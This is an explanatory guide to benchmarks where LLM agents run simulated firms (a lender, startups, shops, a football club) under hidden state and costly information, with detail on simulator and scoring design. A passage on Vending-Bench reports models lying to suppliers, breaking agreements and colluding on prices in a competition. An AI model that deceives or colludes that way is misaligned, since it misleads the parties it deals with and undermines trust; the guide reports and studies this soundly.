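# How to evaluate LLM agents on long-horizon resource allocation when the state is hidden and information costs

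## What is being tested, and how it differs from answering questions

Simulated-business evaluations put a language-model agent in charge of scarce resources, usually a small firm's money, over many periods. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools and act. A period is one step of simulated time, such as a day, a week or a month, and a run lasts from the first period to the last or until insolvency. The agent cannot see everything that affects the firm, and finding out more often uses up money, time or a limited supply of calls. Many later designs build on Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business, and by late 2026 researchers had built similar simulations of startups, online shops, a lender, a rental business and a football club.

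Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) built *CEO-BENCH* to fill a gap left by older tests. They observe that tasks such as fixing a software bug or completing a web workflow have a clear goal, a short period of action and quick feedback. In *CEO-BENCH*, an agent has to keep a software company solvent for 500 simulated days, and feedback often comes late.

### One month as finance chief

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the agent chief financial officer of a consumer lender. Their simulator, EnterpriseArena, starts the firm with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers, an average loan of $10,000 and no debt. The horizon, or the length of a run if the firm survives, is 132 months. Under the solvency rule, the run ends with a score of zero if cash falls below zero.

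At the start of each month, the agent gets only the date, a description of its tools and the five most recent notes from its own notepad. It has no transcript of the previous month because the harness (the prompt, loop, memory and limits around the model) clears the conversation at the end of each month.

The agent can then use four information tools. The first returns the cash balance as a single number. The second fetches past financial documents, which can lag well behind the firm's real condition. The third returns market and economic history up to the current month, and the fourth projects cash flow from whatever assumptions the agent supplies. The agent can make up to 20 tool calls a month, and each call takes $5,000 off the final score.

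After that, the agent takes its one action for the month. It can close the books, request funding, or pass. Closing the books is the only way to get accurate, up-to-date accounts, but an agent that does so can't request funding that month.

In one run that Han and colleagues published, GPT-5.4 made nine calls in its first month. It read that the firm had generated $170,000 of operating cash over the past year while lending out $65.9 million and collecting only $13.8 million in repayments. It correctly identified the danger that growth in lending was using up the cash. It then ran a projection on the default assumptions, which showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million within a year, and passed.

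Passing only moves the agent to the next month, while a funding request also has an uncertain result that arrives later. Suppose the agent requests $20 million of debt. The simulator randomly draws success or failure, with odds that depend on credit conditions and how much the firm already owes. A successful request yields between 70% and 100% of the amount, or $17 million on average, and the money arrives after one to six months, with each delay equally likely. If the firm will run out of cash in three months, even a successful request has only a half chance of arriving in time. The paper is inconsistent about the interest rate, which matters for anyone rebuilding the simulator. In the main text, the rate is set at settlement and unknown at the time of the request, but the appendix lists it as visible when the agent makes the request.

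### The setting as a decision process

The usual formal description is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, a simulated online shop, give the fullest version among these benchmarks, following a 1998 treatment by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra. It has eight parts, ⟨S, A, P, O, Z, R, μ₀, H⟩. Fitted to the lender, they are:

- **S**, the states. A state *s* holds everything the simulator needs to produce the next month: cash, loans, debts, money on its way, the point reached in the economic cycle.
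- **A**, the actions open to the agent.
- **P(s′ | s, a)**, the transition rule: the probability that state *s* turns into *s′* after action *a*. For the lender this combines random monthly shocks to margins and growth with a fixed economic path taken from historical data.
- **O**, the possible observations, and **Z(o | s′, a)**, the probability of seeing *o* once action *a* has led to *s′*.
- **R**, the reward.
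- **μ₀**, the distribution from which the starting state comes.
- **H**, the horizon, here 132.

A policy π is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into the next action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, J(π). Shi and colleagues give no reward until the end, when the reward is the shop's net assets. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a startup for a year, and the reward at each step is the change in company funds. These changes add up to final funds minus starting funds, and every agent starts with the same sum, so the total reward also depends only on what the agent has at the end.

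A textbook solver is given P and Z and only needs to plan, whereas a language-model agent has to work out the rules as it acts. *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), a set of three simulated economies, leaves the governing equations out of the prompt by design. The formalism still applies, because an unknown constant, such as how sharply demand falls when prices rise, counts as a part of the state that never changes. An agent can therefore face uncertainty even when the simulator is not random. The transitions in YC-Bench are deterministic, but the agent still has to guess because it cannot see which clients will inflate the work after it signs.

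### What the agent can carry instead of the state

Since the agent never sees *s*, the best it can hold is a probability for each state the firm might be in. This is the belief state, *b*. In plain words, it is a view of how the firm is probably doing, together with how sure one is entitled to be. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the correct update is

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

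The sum on the right moves the old belief forward in time, and the factor Z then corrects it using what the agent has just seen.

An example with invented numbers shows both halves. Suppose a loan book is either sound or failing, and the agent initially puts the chance of failing at 10%. Each month, a sound book has a 5% chance of starting to fail, and a failing book never recovers. If the agent doesn't check for a year, the chance that the book is still sound drops to 0.9 × 0.95¹², or 49%, so the agent's belief that it is failing should rise from 10% to 51% without any new information. If the agent then checks the balance and finds it falling, which happens 80% of the time with a failing book and 30% of the time with a sound one, that belief should rise to 74%.

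These harnesses don't compute that update. The agent's belief is whatever the model infers from its context and notes, and it goes stale if the agent doesn't refresh it. Near the end of the GPT-5.4 run, the model wrote "Cash is healthy at $6.3M, no debt", but that figure was a month old and it had $0.55 million left.

Gathering more information doesn't always solve this problem. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent manage a football club for 20 years, during which players' true abilities stay hidden, even from their own club. Each scout has a permanent bias, so repeated reports from one scout converge on the player's true ability plus that bias. An agent that treats a hundred such reports as independent measurements will become confident in a wrong estimate.

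### Looking and acting

An information tool changes what the agent believes about the business but, apart from its price, has no effect on the business itself. A state-changing action alters the business and may also teach the agent something. The distinction matters in test design because a free, unlimited information tool removes much of the difficulty that the hidden state was meant to create.

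Real designs do not fully separate gathering information from allocating resources. In EnterpriseArena, closing the books mainly provides information, but it competes with fundraising for the action slot. In the football simulation, an agent can learn a seller's lowest price only by bidding, and each rejected bid raises the price that the seller will accept. A milder case is the rental shop in *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), where customers reveal their tastes in their replies to quotations, so the agent has to risk a sale to learn about demand.

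### Why this is unlike an exam

A conventional finance test for a language model might have several hundred questions, each with the relevant documents attached and an answer in the key. The order of the questions doesn't matter, and getting one wrong doesn't affect the next.

In a run, each decision the agent makes partly determines the situation it faces next. Huang and colleagues give the example of a single tent. Renting it to a walk-in customer today brings in money now, but the agent has already accepted a booking for later in the week, and the tent must be returned and cleaned before then. In YC-Bench, a missed deadline costs the startup 35% of the advertised fee and lowers its standing in that line of work, which shuts it out of better-paid tasks. Each completed task also permanently raises the salaries of the staff who did it.

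A run also has no answer key. No one can mark a decision to pass in month 14 as correct, because whether it was wise depends on later shocks and on what the agent does next. The grader sees how the firm ended up. This is a strength because the agent can't score by sounding sensible, but it is also a weakness because a lucky gamble and a sound plan can finish with the same balance. Huang and colleagues partly address this weakness with local counterfactual tests, in which they look for more profitable uses of the equipment at particular points in a run. Exam-style marking takes fewer resources, and its results are far easier to trace to a cause.

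Feedback arrives after varying delays. In MerchantBench, the shop pays the supplier as soon as an order is placed. The sale price becomes a receivable only on delivery and turns into cash later. A refund or a bad review may surface after the agent has listed many more units of the same product. The agent then has to connect that feedback with an earlier decision that may no longer be in its context.

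The finance chief also has to notice that there is a question to ask, whereas an exam supplies both the question and the evidence. For example, it has to decide, unprompted, when to check the cash flow statement. In months 1 to 27 of its run, GPT-5.4 called no tools in 15 months, and it never reopened the financial documents where it had read about the cash drain.

One EcoGym environment combines question answering with resource allocation. The agent is a freelancer whose paid jobs are adapted from existing question sets in mathematics, finance, law and programming. Another language model checks each answer against a reference. Every job uses energy, failures raise stress, and the agent pays living costs daily. The run ends if money or energy hits zero or stress reaches its ceiling. The agent has to choose which questions to take and when to rest, so its result depends only partly on accuracy.

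Errors also add up differently. On a 500-question test, one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score within about 1.3 points of that two times in three. A longer test averages out this noise. Now suppose an agent has a 1% chance each month of making a mistake that bankrupts the firm. It survives 132 months with probability 0.99¹³², or 27%. At 0.1% a month, the probability is 88%. This model is crude because many mistakes are recoverable, and an agent that errs in one month is more likely to err in the next. Still, it shows why a difference in reliability too small to notice on an exam can determine whether an agent survives a long run, and why a longer horizon makes the test harsher rather than more precise.

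A more precise estimate requires more runs, which are expensive. Han and colleagues ran each model five times, Chen and colleagues three times, and Huang and colleagues once on each of two world seeds (the numbers that fix a simulator's random events). An agent with a true survival rate of 27% would fail all five runs about one time in five.

### Every answer right, and still bankrupt

Suppose a shop with $2,000 buys an item for $50, sells it for $75 and receives the money 20 days after the sale. It sells five a day. If asked, a model could correctly say that the gross margin is one third, that each sale is profitable and that, other things equal, the shop should want more sales like these. But the shop also pays out $250 a day with nothing coming in, so it runs out of cash at the end of day 8, by which time it has earned $1,000 of gross profit on paper. To prevent this, the model would have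 to work out, without being asked, how many orders the shop could afford to take this week.

Agents do go bankrupt early in similar ways. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which also has agents run an online shop for a year, reports two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled.

The lender failed more slowly. GPT-5.4's first-month analysis was good, and its decision to wait seemed right for two years, as cash rose to $40.3 million by month 24. When conditions worsened, the agent kept passing, relying on figures it had stopped checking, and the run ended in month 59. The firm had lasted about as long as its passive runway, the time a firm lasts if the agent does nothing. This is a single run by a model that newer ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current agents. But it illustrates the gap very well, because the transcript contains the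 correct diagnosis in the first month.

He and colleagues report that models with similar scores on standard benchmarks performed very differently when running the startup. With only three seeds per model, the result is suggestive, and it doesn't establish which missing skill is responsible. It is still evidence against treating a high benchmark score as a substitute for a run.

### An older line of experiments

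Psychologists were studying how people handle this kind of problem decades ago. In a 1992 review, which Huang and colleagues cite, Berndt Brehmer described dynamic decision making as a series of dependent decisions in a situation that changes both by itself and because of what the decision maker does. His participants fought simulated forest fires. Brehmer also insisted on real time, so the fire spread while people thought. The language-model versions have mostly dropped this requirement. In FM-Bench, for example, time passes only when the agent chooses to advance it.

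The closest precedent is probably the beer game, which John Sterman analysed in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each sees only its own stock and incoming orders, and deliveries take weeks. Customer demand rises once, early on, then stays flat, yet players' orders swing wildly, and Sterman found average costs around ten times the achievable minimum. He attributed this to players paying too little attention to goods they had ordered but not yet received. An agent with a pending funding request must likewise keep track of money it has requested but not yet received.

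### Eight benchmarks by structure

The revised abstract of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* lists five requirements for this kind of test: binding commitments, partial observability, delayed consequences, hard resource budgets and shifting dynamics. The benchmarks below include these to different degrees. The company Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, in late 2025.

| Benchmark | Period and horizon | Hidden from the agent | Price of information | End of a run | Basis of the score |
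|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, Han and colleagues | Month; 132 months | Accurate accounts until the books close; the future economy | 20 calls a month, each with a score penalty; accurate accounts take the month's one move | Cash below zero, or month 132 | Revenue multiple plus cash, less tool penalty |
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | Weekly decisions; 500 days | Customer satisfaction, willingness to pay, competitors' schedules | Cash for market research | Cash below zero, or day 500 | Final cash |
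| OutfitterBench, Huang and colleagues | Day; 200 days, then 14 of settlement | Future requests, customers' budgets and tastes | Tastes emerge only through dealings with customers | Close of settlement, day 214 | Cash plus equipment resale value, less liabilities |
| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs | Day; one year | Demand; which suppliers deal honestly | Simulated time | More than ten days in a row of unpaid fees, or the year's end | Final bank balance |
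| EcoGym, OPPO AI Agent Team | Day; 365 days | Demand curves, burnout threshold or platform dynamics | In the vending economy, a product search takes one of four daily actions | Vending: no cash and a long spell without sales. Freelance: no money or energy, or maximum stress. Platform: too few users. Otherwise day 365 | Net worth, income or average daily users |
| YC-Bench, He and colleagues | From event to event; one year | Which clients inflate the work | Unlimited queries; bad clients show only through failed tasks | Funds below zero, or the year's end | Final funds |
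| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | 12-hour windows; 365 days | Demand, product risks, pending order outcomes | Time within the window | Security deposit exhausted, or final settlement | Cash, deposit, funds in transit and receivables |
| FM-Bench, Wang and colleagues | About 19 stops a season; 20 years | Players' true ability; sellers' lowest prices | 30 queries a stop | A fourth firing or insolvency, or year 20 | Honours, added net worth and squad value |

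The benchmarks differ most in what an agent must give up to get information. In YC-Bench, an agent can make unlimited queries between events, so the difficulty is in drawing the right conclusions from failed tasks and recording them before the harness cuts the history to 20 turns. In EnterpriseArena and EcoGym's vending economy, gathering information can take the place of acting. The consequences of insolvency also differ. It is final for the lender, while the football club can be revived up to three times with a reduced score. The ranking of two agents could therefore reverse between these benchmarks without either result being wrong.

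## Writing the simulator

A simulator's designer has to decide early which resources will be scarce, because many of the other rules exist to keep them scarce. In EnterpriseArena, these are cash and actions, and the agent gets only one action a month. The lender's everyday business runs automatically, and the agent cannot slow lending, charge borrowers more or cut costs. This makes the test narrower than a finance chief's job, but it also makes the mechanics simple enough to work through by hand.

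Cash is a less reliable constraint in a firm that can grow. An agent in CEO-Bench starts with $1 million and no customers, so early mistakes are dangerous. If it reaches $10 million, money probably stops limiting it much. Huang and colleagues avoid this in OutfitterBench with a capital ceiling. Their rental shop starts with 3,000 yuan in cash and 27 pieces of equipment that cost 1,141.83 yuan, and the ceiling is 1,000 yuan above that cost:

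B + I ≤ 2,141.83

B is the purchase cost of the equipment the shop owns, and I is the cost of orders on their way. Rental income adds cash but never raises the ceiling, so a shop with plenty of money on day 150 may still have to sell a tent before it can buy a cookware set. The sale brings in cash at once but frees room under the ceiling only the next morning. Huang and colleagues also made the warehouse so large that storage hardly matters. This leaves the ceiling as the one main limit on fleet size, which makes the results easier to interpret.

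### The lender's state and its monthly noise

The lender's state has to include the interest rate on each debt and the number of successful equity rounds so far, as well as cash, loans and the other items listed earlier. If a builder leaves one of these out, two firms with the same recorded state can have different futures, and the simulator no longer fits the decision process described earlier.

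Han and colleagues then update each of the firm's four operating indicators every month using x′ = x + ε, where ε is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These settings are from the March 2026 version. The revised abstract still describes a 132-month simulator of a lending firm.

| Indicator | What it controls | σ | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Share of revenue left after direct costs | 2.0 points | 10 to 80 |
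| EBITDA margin | Share left after operating costs | 1.5 points | 0 to 60 |
| User growth rate | Growth in the customer base | 0.5 points | None |
| Collection rate | Share of money owed that turns into cash | 0.04 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

The collection rate always varies around a fixed 0.97, but the rule doesn't specify what *x* is for the other three indicators, so anyone rebuilding the simulator has to decide. If *x* is last month's noisy value, the shocks accumulate, and the standard deviation of gross margin after 132 months is 2.0 × √132, or 23 points, before the limits apply. If *x* is a value from a fixed industry path, gross margin rarely strays more than four points from that path. Falling margins alone could ruin a firm in the first version, which is very unlikely in the second.

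Limits also shift averages. The collection rate has a mean setting of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1.00, which is less than one standard deviation above the mean. The simulator therefore caps about 23% of draws at the top and almost none at the bottom, which lowers the average to 0.965. The difference is small, but a builder who checks the simulator against its stated settings will find it.

A more serious simplification is that the four shocks are independent. In a real downturn, margins shrink in the same months that borrowers stop paying. With independent draws, gross margin and collections both land in their worst 5% in 1 month out of 400 on average, and about 72% of runs would never include such a month. Economic conditions also affect the firm's results, which restores some of the correlation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise may miss rare, extreme events.

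Their results give a rough idea of how much the noise matters. Llama-3.3-70B never requested funding in its five runs, so its firms had only their starting cash and whatever they earned. They lasted 38 months on average, with a standard deviation of 11. An agent therefore can't calculate the date of insolvency in advance, but it can know that the firm is unlikely to last anywhere near 132 months without new money.

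### Raising money

When the agent requests funding, the chance of success is the product of two numbers:

p = p_macro × m_company

The first is a base rate set by market conditions. It follows the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, for equity and interest rates for debt. The second is a penalty for the firm's own history or condition. For equity, the penalty is 0.75ⁿ, where *n* is the number of earlier successful rounds.

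Each completed equity round permanently multiplies the chance that a later request succeeds by 0.75. If the base chance is 0.6 and the firm has already completed two rounds, the next request has a 0.6 × 0.75², or about 0.34, chance of success. A successful request yields 85% of the amount requested on average, so a $10 million request is worth 0.34 × 0.85 × $10 million, or about $2.9 million, in expectation. The same request as a first round would be worth $5.1 million.

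The money also has to arrive before the firm runs out of cash. With the delay of one to six months, a successful raise arrives in time with probability min(*r*, 6)/6 if the firm has *r* months left. The table combines this probability with the odds of 0.34. The last column assumes that the agent makes a new request every month, that market conditions don't change and that a success still counts as a round even if its money arrives too late.

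| Months of cash left | One request succeeds and arrives in time | At least one of the monthly requests does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 28% | 60% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% |
| 3 | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% |

Waiting until two months are left instead of six cuts the chance of rescue from 73% to 16%. In one published run, Qwen3.5-397B first requested funding in month 33, when the firm had $261,000 left, and the firm became insolvent. Foresight matters here because funding arrives after a delay. If money arrived immediately, an agent could ignore the future and raise funds whenever the balance looked low.

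Debt has a different penalty, which depends on leverage. If L is the ratio of debt to equity,

m_company = max(0, 1 − 1.5 × max(0, L − 0.5))

Leverage (L) carries no penalty up to 0.5. The odds of getting a loan fall to 70% of the base rate at L = 0.7 and 25% at L = 1, and above about 1.17 the firm can't borrow at all. The interest rate is the two-year Treasury yield plus a corporate bond spread, plus five percentage points for each unit of leverage above 0.5. In the first month of GPT-5.4's run, the yield was 0.55% and the spread was 1.50%, so a firm with no debt would have paid 2.05%.

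Leverage can rise without any new borrowing. The lender starts with $15 million in cash and $50 million in loans, so its book equity is about $65 million. Suppose it later owes $39 million, which gives L = 0.6 and a multiplier of 0.85. If losses then reduce equity to $45 million, L rises to 0.87 and the multiplier falls to 0.45. Credit becomes scarce just when the firm needs it. This is realistic, and it puts an agent that plans to borrow in emergencies at a disadvantage.

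That example uses book equity, but the lender also has 10.5 million shares at $10 each. If equity means the value of those shares, $105 million, the penalty begins at $52.5 million of debt instead of $32.5 million. A published formula should define every input so that two teams following it don't build different tests.

The published odds also don't depend on the amount requested, so a request for $100 million of equity is as likely to succeed as one for $1 million. Equity also brings no interest or repayments. The two finance professionals who played the simulation raised $207.1 million on average from roughly three successful requests each, so very large requests can succeed. Anyone copying these rules should cap the amount or make the odds fall with size. Otherwise an agent may do better by making one huge request early in the run than by carefully estimating what the firm needs.

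### A market that responds to the agent

CEO-Bench puts most of its detail into customers. Chen and colleagues define 26 customer groups and simulate individuals within each. Every customer gets a private budget, minimum quality, usage level and sensitivity to advertising, drawn from the group's distribution. These preferences drift during the run.

A customer subscribes only if the product's perceived quality is at least as high as the quality that customer requires, which rises with the price. On a billing day, the customer compares all available plans, picks the one that exceeds the requirement by the most, and cancels if none is good enough. The agent can influence perceived quality through development spending, which raises it, and through outages, unresolved support tickets, tight usage limits and in-product advertising, which lower it.

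Satisfaction carries over from day to day as a moving average, so an outage still affects it after service returns. Satisfaction also changes the firm's reputation in that customer group, and some of the change spreads to related groups. Reputation is one of six factors that multiply together to determine how many prospects arrive. The others are market saturation, the season, the economy, reactions to the firm's social media posts and temporary surges in demand. If all six fall by 10%, new prospects fall by 47%. An agent that sees only the drop will find it hard to tell which factors caused it.

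Rivals raise customers' expectations at irregular intervals. Each time, expectations rise by the larger of two amounts. One is the size of a random launch, which tends to grow as the run goes on. The other is the share of the agent's general product improvements that rivals copy.

Suppose the agent has accumulated 10 points of general improvement and rivals copy 35% of it. Expectations then rise by 3.5 points, and 6.5 points remain for rivals to copy later. The agent's lead has shrunk, even though its product is no worse. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy, so an agent that learns this can keep its lead for longer.

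Chen and colleagues tested how much the rivals matter by rerunning the simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the standard version, rivals copy between 20% and 50% of the accumulated improvement. The test lowered that share to 30%, 20% and 10%, then removed the adaptive part, and finally removed competition altogether. Weaker rivals generally made the task easier, and removing them made it much easier, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty.

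The test shows that competition affects the outcome, but not that agents fail because they adapt badly. Rivals also make the business less profitable for an agent that adapts perfectly, because it has to spend more to keep the same customers. Running a fixed rule through the same five settings would help separate these effects. If the rule gained as much as the agent when the rivals were removed, the agent's gain would mostly reflect a more profitable market. If the agent gained far more, that would be better evidence of a problem with adaptation. The result also comes from one model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for a stronger one.

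### Delays and commitments

Delays affect how long a run has to be. In CEO-Bench, research projects take a random number of days and have a random benefit. Corporate customers take longer to reply to offers when the economy is weak. Market research describes conditions on the day it finishes, so an agent that orders it ahead of a decision may act on slightly old information.

The best Claude Fable 5 run followed this pattern. Its cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent paid for development and advertising, but it ended with $12.6 million. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting balance. They interpret this as a weakness in pursuing short-term goals, which is somewhat plausible because the agents knew about the shorter horizon and could have spent less. But a builder who wants to reward investment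 should make the horizon several times longer than the longest payback period, or cautious agents will look better than they are.

OutfitterBench goes furthest in making earlier decisions constrain later ones. A returned tent can't go out again the same day. It joins a cleaning queue that handles 30 units of work each morning, and because all equipment shares this queue, a muddy tent can delay a sleeping bag that another customer has booked.

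Once a customer confirms a booking, the agent must supply the agreed products on the agreed dates at the agreed price. The simulator doesn't check whether the equipment will be available, because an automatic check would do much of the agent's planning for it. The agent could keep accepting bookings until the simulator rejected one. Without the check, the agent has to notice for itself when two bookings need the same lantern.

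The shop can break a promise, at a price that depends on notice. If it gives N days' notice, between zero and seven, it pays this share of the booking's first-day rent:

α(N) = 1 − 0.75 × N/7

Cancelling a booking with a first-day rent of 40 yuan costs 40 yuan on the day, 27.14 three days ahead, and 10 a week ahead. The shop also refunds whatever the customer has prepaid.

This schedule lets the agent choose between honoring a booking and paying to cancel it. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that two bookings needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It paid 7.86 yuan to cancel a booking worth 13.20 and kept one worth 73.50. If cancellation were free, the agent could accept every booking and sort out the conflicts later. Without any way to cancel, a single early mistake could spoil the rest of the run, and we would learn little from the score about how well the agent recovers.

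The lender's commitments are cruder but last longer. It must pay interest on any debt and eventually repay it, and each successful equity round permanently lowers the odds that the next will succeed.

### Replayed history or a generated world

EnterpriseArena simulates an economy using the actual monthly values of GDP, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and stock-market measures from January 2015 to December 2025. Han and colleagues replaced the dates with anonymous labels to stop models from using what they learned about those years in training, a risk that a later section examines. They describe the economy as moving between regimes at random in one paragraph of the appendix, but as following a fixed path in the main text and the table of settings.

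Replaying historical data saves the builder from having to model the economy and justify the equations, because interest rates, unemployment and share prices already move together in plausible ways. But there is only one history, so conditions turn against the lender at the same point in every run, and most failures occur between months 40 and 60. Extra runs average out the firm's own luck, but they don't test how the agent would handle a recession in month 10.

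This also limits what we can conclude from success. The human players built up cash in the first 20 months and came through the downturn comfortably. Han and colleagues describe this as anticipating the change, but it could equally be a habit of raising money early, which happens to work well in this history. Changing when the downturn occurs would help separate the two explanations.

CEO-Bench generates its economy instead. An index of business conditions follows a regular wave, with random shocks that gradually fade, and the agent sees only delayed averages. A builder can produce any number of such economies and make recessions longer or deeper. But crises come only in the forms the builder thought to include, and a regular wave is easier to predict than a real business cycle. Being able to generate many worlds also doesn't help if an evaluation uses only one. Chen and colleagues ran every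 model with the same random seed, so their published results depend on one generated world, much as Han and colleagues' results depend on one historical path.

OutfitterBench replays Beijing's weather by calendar date and generates customers around it, with more trips at weekends and on holidays. Replay suits weather, which the agent can't affect, better than demand, because past sales reflect the prices and stock of the shop that made them. Huang and colleagues also generate the forecasts, by taking the real weather and adding errors that depend on how far ahead the forecast is.

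Historical data can also cause licensing problems. The public release of OutfitterBench replaces the weather series from the published experiments with an openly licensed one. The business rules are the same, but the simulated worlds differ somewhat from those used for the published scores.

Generated worlds seem the better default for testing resource allocation, provided that the builder fits them to real data and uses many of them. A historical path is still valuable as one world among others. A compromise is to cut the historical record into blocks of a year or two and join them in random order. Each block keeps its internal relationships, but the builder has to smooth the joins so that interest rates don't jump by four points overnight.

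### Rules or language models as counterparties

A simulated supplier or customer can follow equations, or it can be another language model that replies to the agent's messages. Chen and colleagues chose equations for almost everything. They object that the language-model suppliers in Vending-Bench and its successor can reward unrealistic promises. An agent might get a discount by promising huge future orders and never placing them. Its score would then depend partly on how readily the supplier model accepts such promises.

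In CEO-Bench's corporate negotiations, the wording of the agent's message makes no difference. The simulator calculates the highest price the buyer would pay for the quality on offer. The buyer's first counter-offer is a fraction of that price, and later ones approach it. For example, if the maximum were $100, the first counter-offer were $60, and the gap shrank by 30% each turn, the next two counter-offers would be $72 and $80.40. After too many turns, the buyer stops replying.

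The weakness of this approach is that an agent can learn the formula. After a few negotiations, it may realise that patience always brings a higher offer and exploit this pattern, which real buyers don't follow. Equations also leave out persuasion, which is part of a chief executive's job, so the test can't measure it.

Andon Labs had already made its suppliers less accommodating by the time of this objection. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries among the second version's additions. These make the agent's job harder but don't really answer the objection, because a supplier that tries to overcharge can still accept a false promise. Andon Labs doesn't appear to have replied to the criticism directly.

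Andon Labs does have a reason to keep language models in the simulation, because it also uses Vending-Bench to study misconduct. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deception as a finding about the model. In a later competition, the rivals were language models too. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A trade-press account, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), adds that Claude Opus 5, which won, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

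None of that could happen with CEO-Bench's rule-based rivals, because they have no inbox. The choice between rule-based and language-model rivals depends on what the builder wants to measure. A test of conduct needs someone the agent can deceive, but in a test of allocation, profits from deception distort the score, and the difficulty changes whenever someone replaces the rival's language model.

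A mixed design can include natural language without letting it control financial outcomes. For example, equations would set the lowest price a supplier will accept, and a language model would only write the emails. CEO-Bench similarly limits the effect of the agent's social media posts. Its simulator scores each customer group's reaction to a post from −1 to 1, and fixed limits restrict how much that score can change the number of prospects.

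Builders who do let a language model set prices can test for the problem Chen and colleagues describe. They can replay the same negotiation many times, adding an unsupported promise to half the messages, and compare the prices. If the promise reliably lowers the price and never hurts the agent later, the supplier needs changing.

### Random numbers that stay matched

To compare two agents fairly, it helps to expose them to the same random events. Using the same seed isn't enough if the whole simulator draws from a single sequence of random numbers. Suppose the next three numbers are 0.42, 0.91 and 0.13. In month 3, one agent passes, so its margin shock uses 0.42 and its growth shock uses 0.91. The other agent requests funding, and the simulator uses 0.42 to decide the outcome, leaving 0.91 for the margin shock and 0.13 for the growth shock. All its later shocks shift as well, so a single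 request changes the conditions it faces for reasons unrelated to the money.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving each part of the simulator its own random number generator. With the same seed, an agent that repeats market research discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever else it does. Under this design, a funding request would not change the margin and growth shocks.

There is still a dependence on order within each part. If fundraising has its own generator, the first request gets the first number, whether the agent makes it in month 3 or month 14. A builder can avoid this by calculating each random number from a label:

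u = h(seed, component, entity, period)

Here *h* is a function that maps each label to a fixed, random-looking number. Every agent that requests funding in month 14 would then get the same random draw, regardless of its earlier requests. Huang and colleagues index their random draws this way, by event and world seed. This seems the more natural choice for the lender, because it resembles a market where some months are better than others for everyone.

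With stable random numbers, an evaluator can also change one decision and see what follows. For their counterfactual tests, Huang and colleagues copied the state of a shop at fixed dates, relaxed one limit on walk-in rentals and reran that day with the same customers. Before trusting the comparison, they required an unchanged copy to reproduce the original transactions exactly, and a simulator that passes this check is much easier to debug.

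EnterpriseArena applies its noise independently in each trial, so two models get different noise. Even if the noise matched perfectly, agents' histories would diverge once their decisions changed which events can occur. For example, a customer who cancels in one run can't complain a month later in that run. A world seed also doesn't determine what a language model writes, which is another disadvantage of using one to play a supplier.

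### Checks before release

The cheapest check is arithmetic. Every period, assets should equal liabilities plus equity, and the change in cash should equal money in minus money out. A final score should also be reproducible from the ledger. Huang and colleagues' figures for GPT 6.1 Sol on the second of their two seeds pass this test:

| Item | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Rent from reservations | 6,513.78 |
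| Rent from walk-in customers | 2,964.00 |
| Charges for damage | 209.65 |
| Net spending on equipment | −1,023.80 |
| Operating expenses | −5,613.39 |
| Value of the starting equipment | −397.06 |
| Value created | 2,653.18 |

Checking accounting identities can reveal money that appears or vanishes by mistake, but a simulator can balance and still describe an absurd business, which expert review is meant to catch. Han and colleagues had two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, check that the statements agreed with each other and that cash, debt and equity changed in realistic ways. The human players have the same years of experience, so they appear to be the same two people. If so, their results are a less useful measure of how an ordinary expert would perform, because they had studied the simulator's output beforehand.

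Source data needs checking too, especially if a language model prepared it. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to turn shopping listings into a catalogue of 46 products. Before freezing the data, they ran fixed checks on capacities and specifications so that a misread listing couldn't, for example, put a tent in the wrong rental category.

Builders should also test their own rules with extreme actions. For the lender, that could mean requesting $1 billion in the first month, requesting funds every month, or doing nothing for 132 months. A policy this crude shouldn't achieve an excellent score. If one does, agents will probably find it eventually.

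Finally, someone has to show that the task is possible. If every agent goes bankrupt, the cause could be poor decisions or a world in which no decision would have helped. In EnterpriseArena, the two finance professionals showed that survival was possible by lasting all 132 months with the same tools and actions as the agents. Chen and colleagues' simple fixed rule survives CEO-Bench with $15.76 million, but it chooses advertising channels from the simulator's own table of how well they work, which agents have to infer from results. This proves that staying solvent is possible, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could do so using only what it can see. The rule-based policy in OutfitterBench uses only information and tools available to the agents, and it stayed solvent in both worlds.

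## Hiding the state and charging for information

Once the simulator works, the builder has to decide how much of it the agent can see. CEO-Bench (Chen et al.) shows the agent only what a real start-up's manager could plausibly see, such as dashboards, database records, social media posts and past negotiations.

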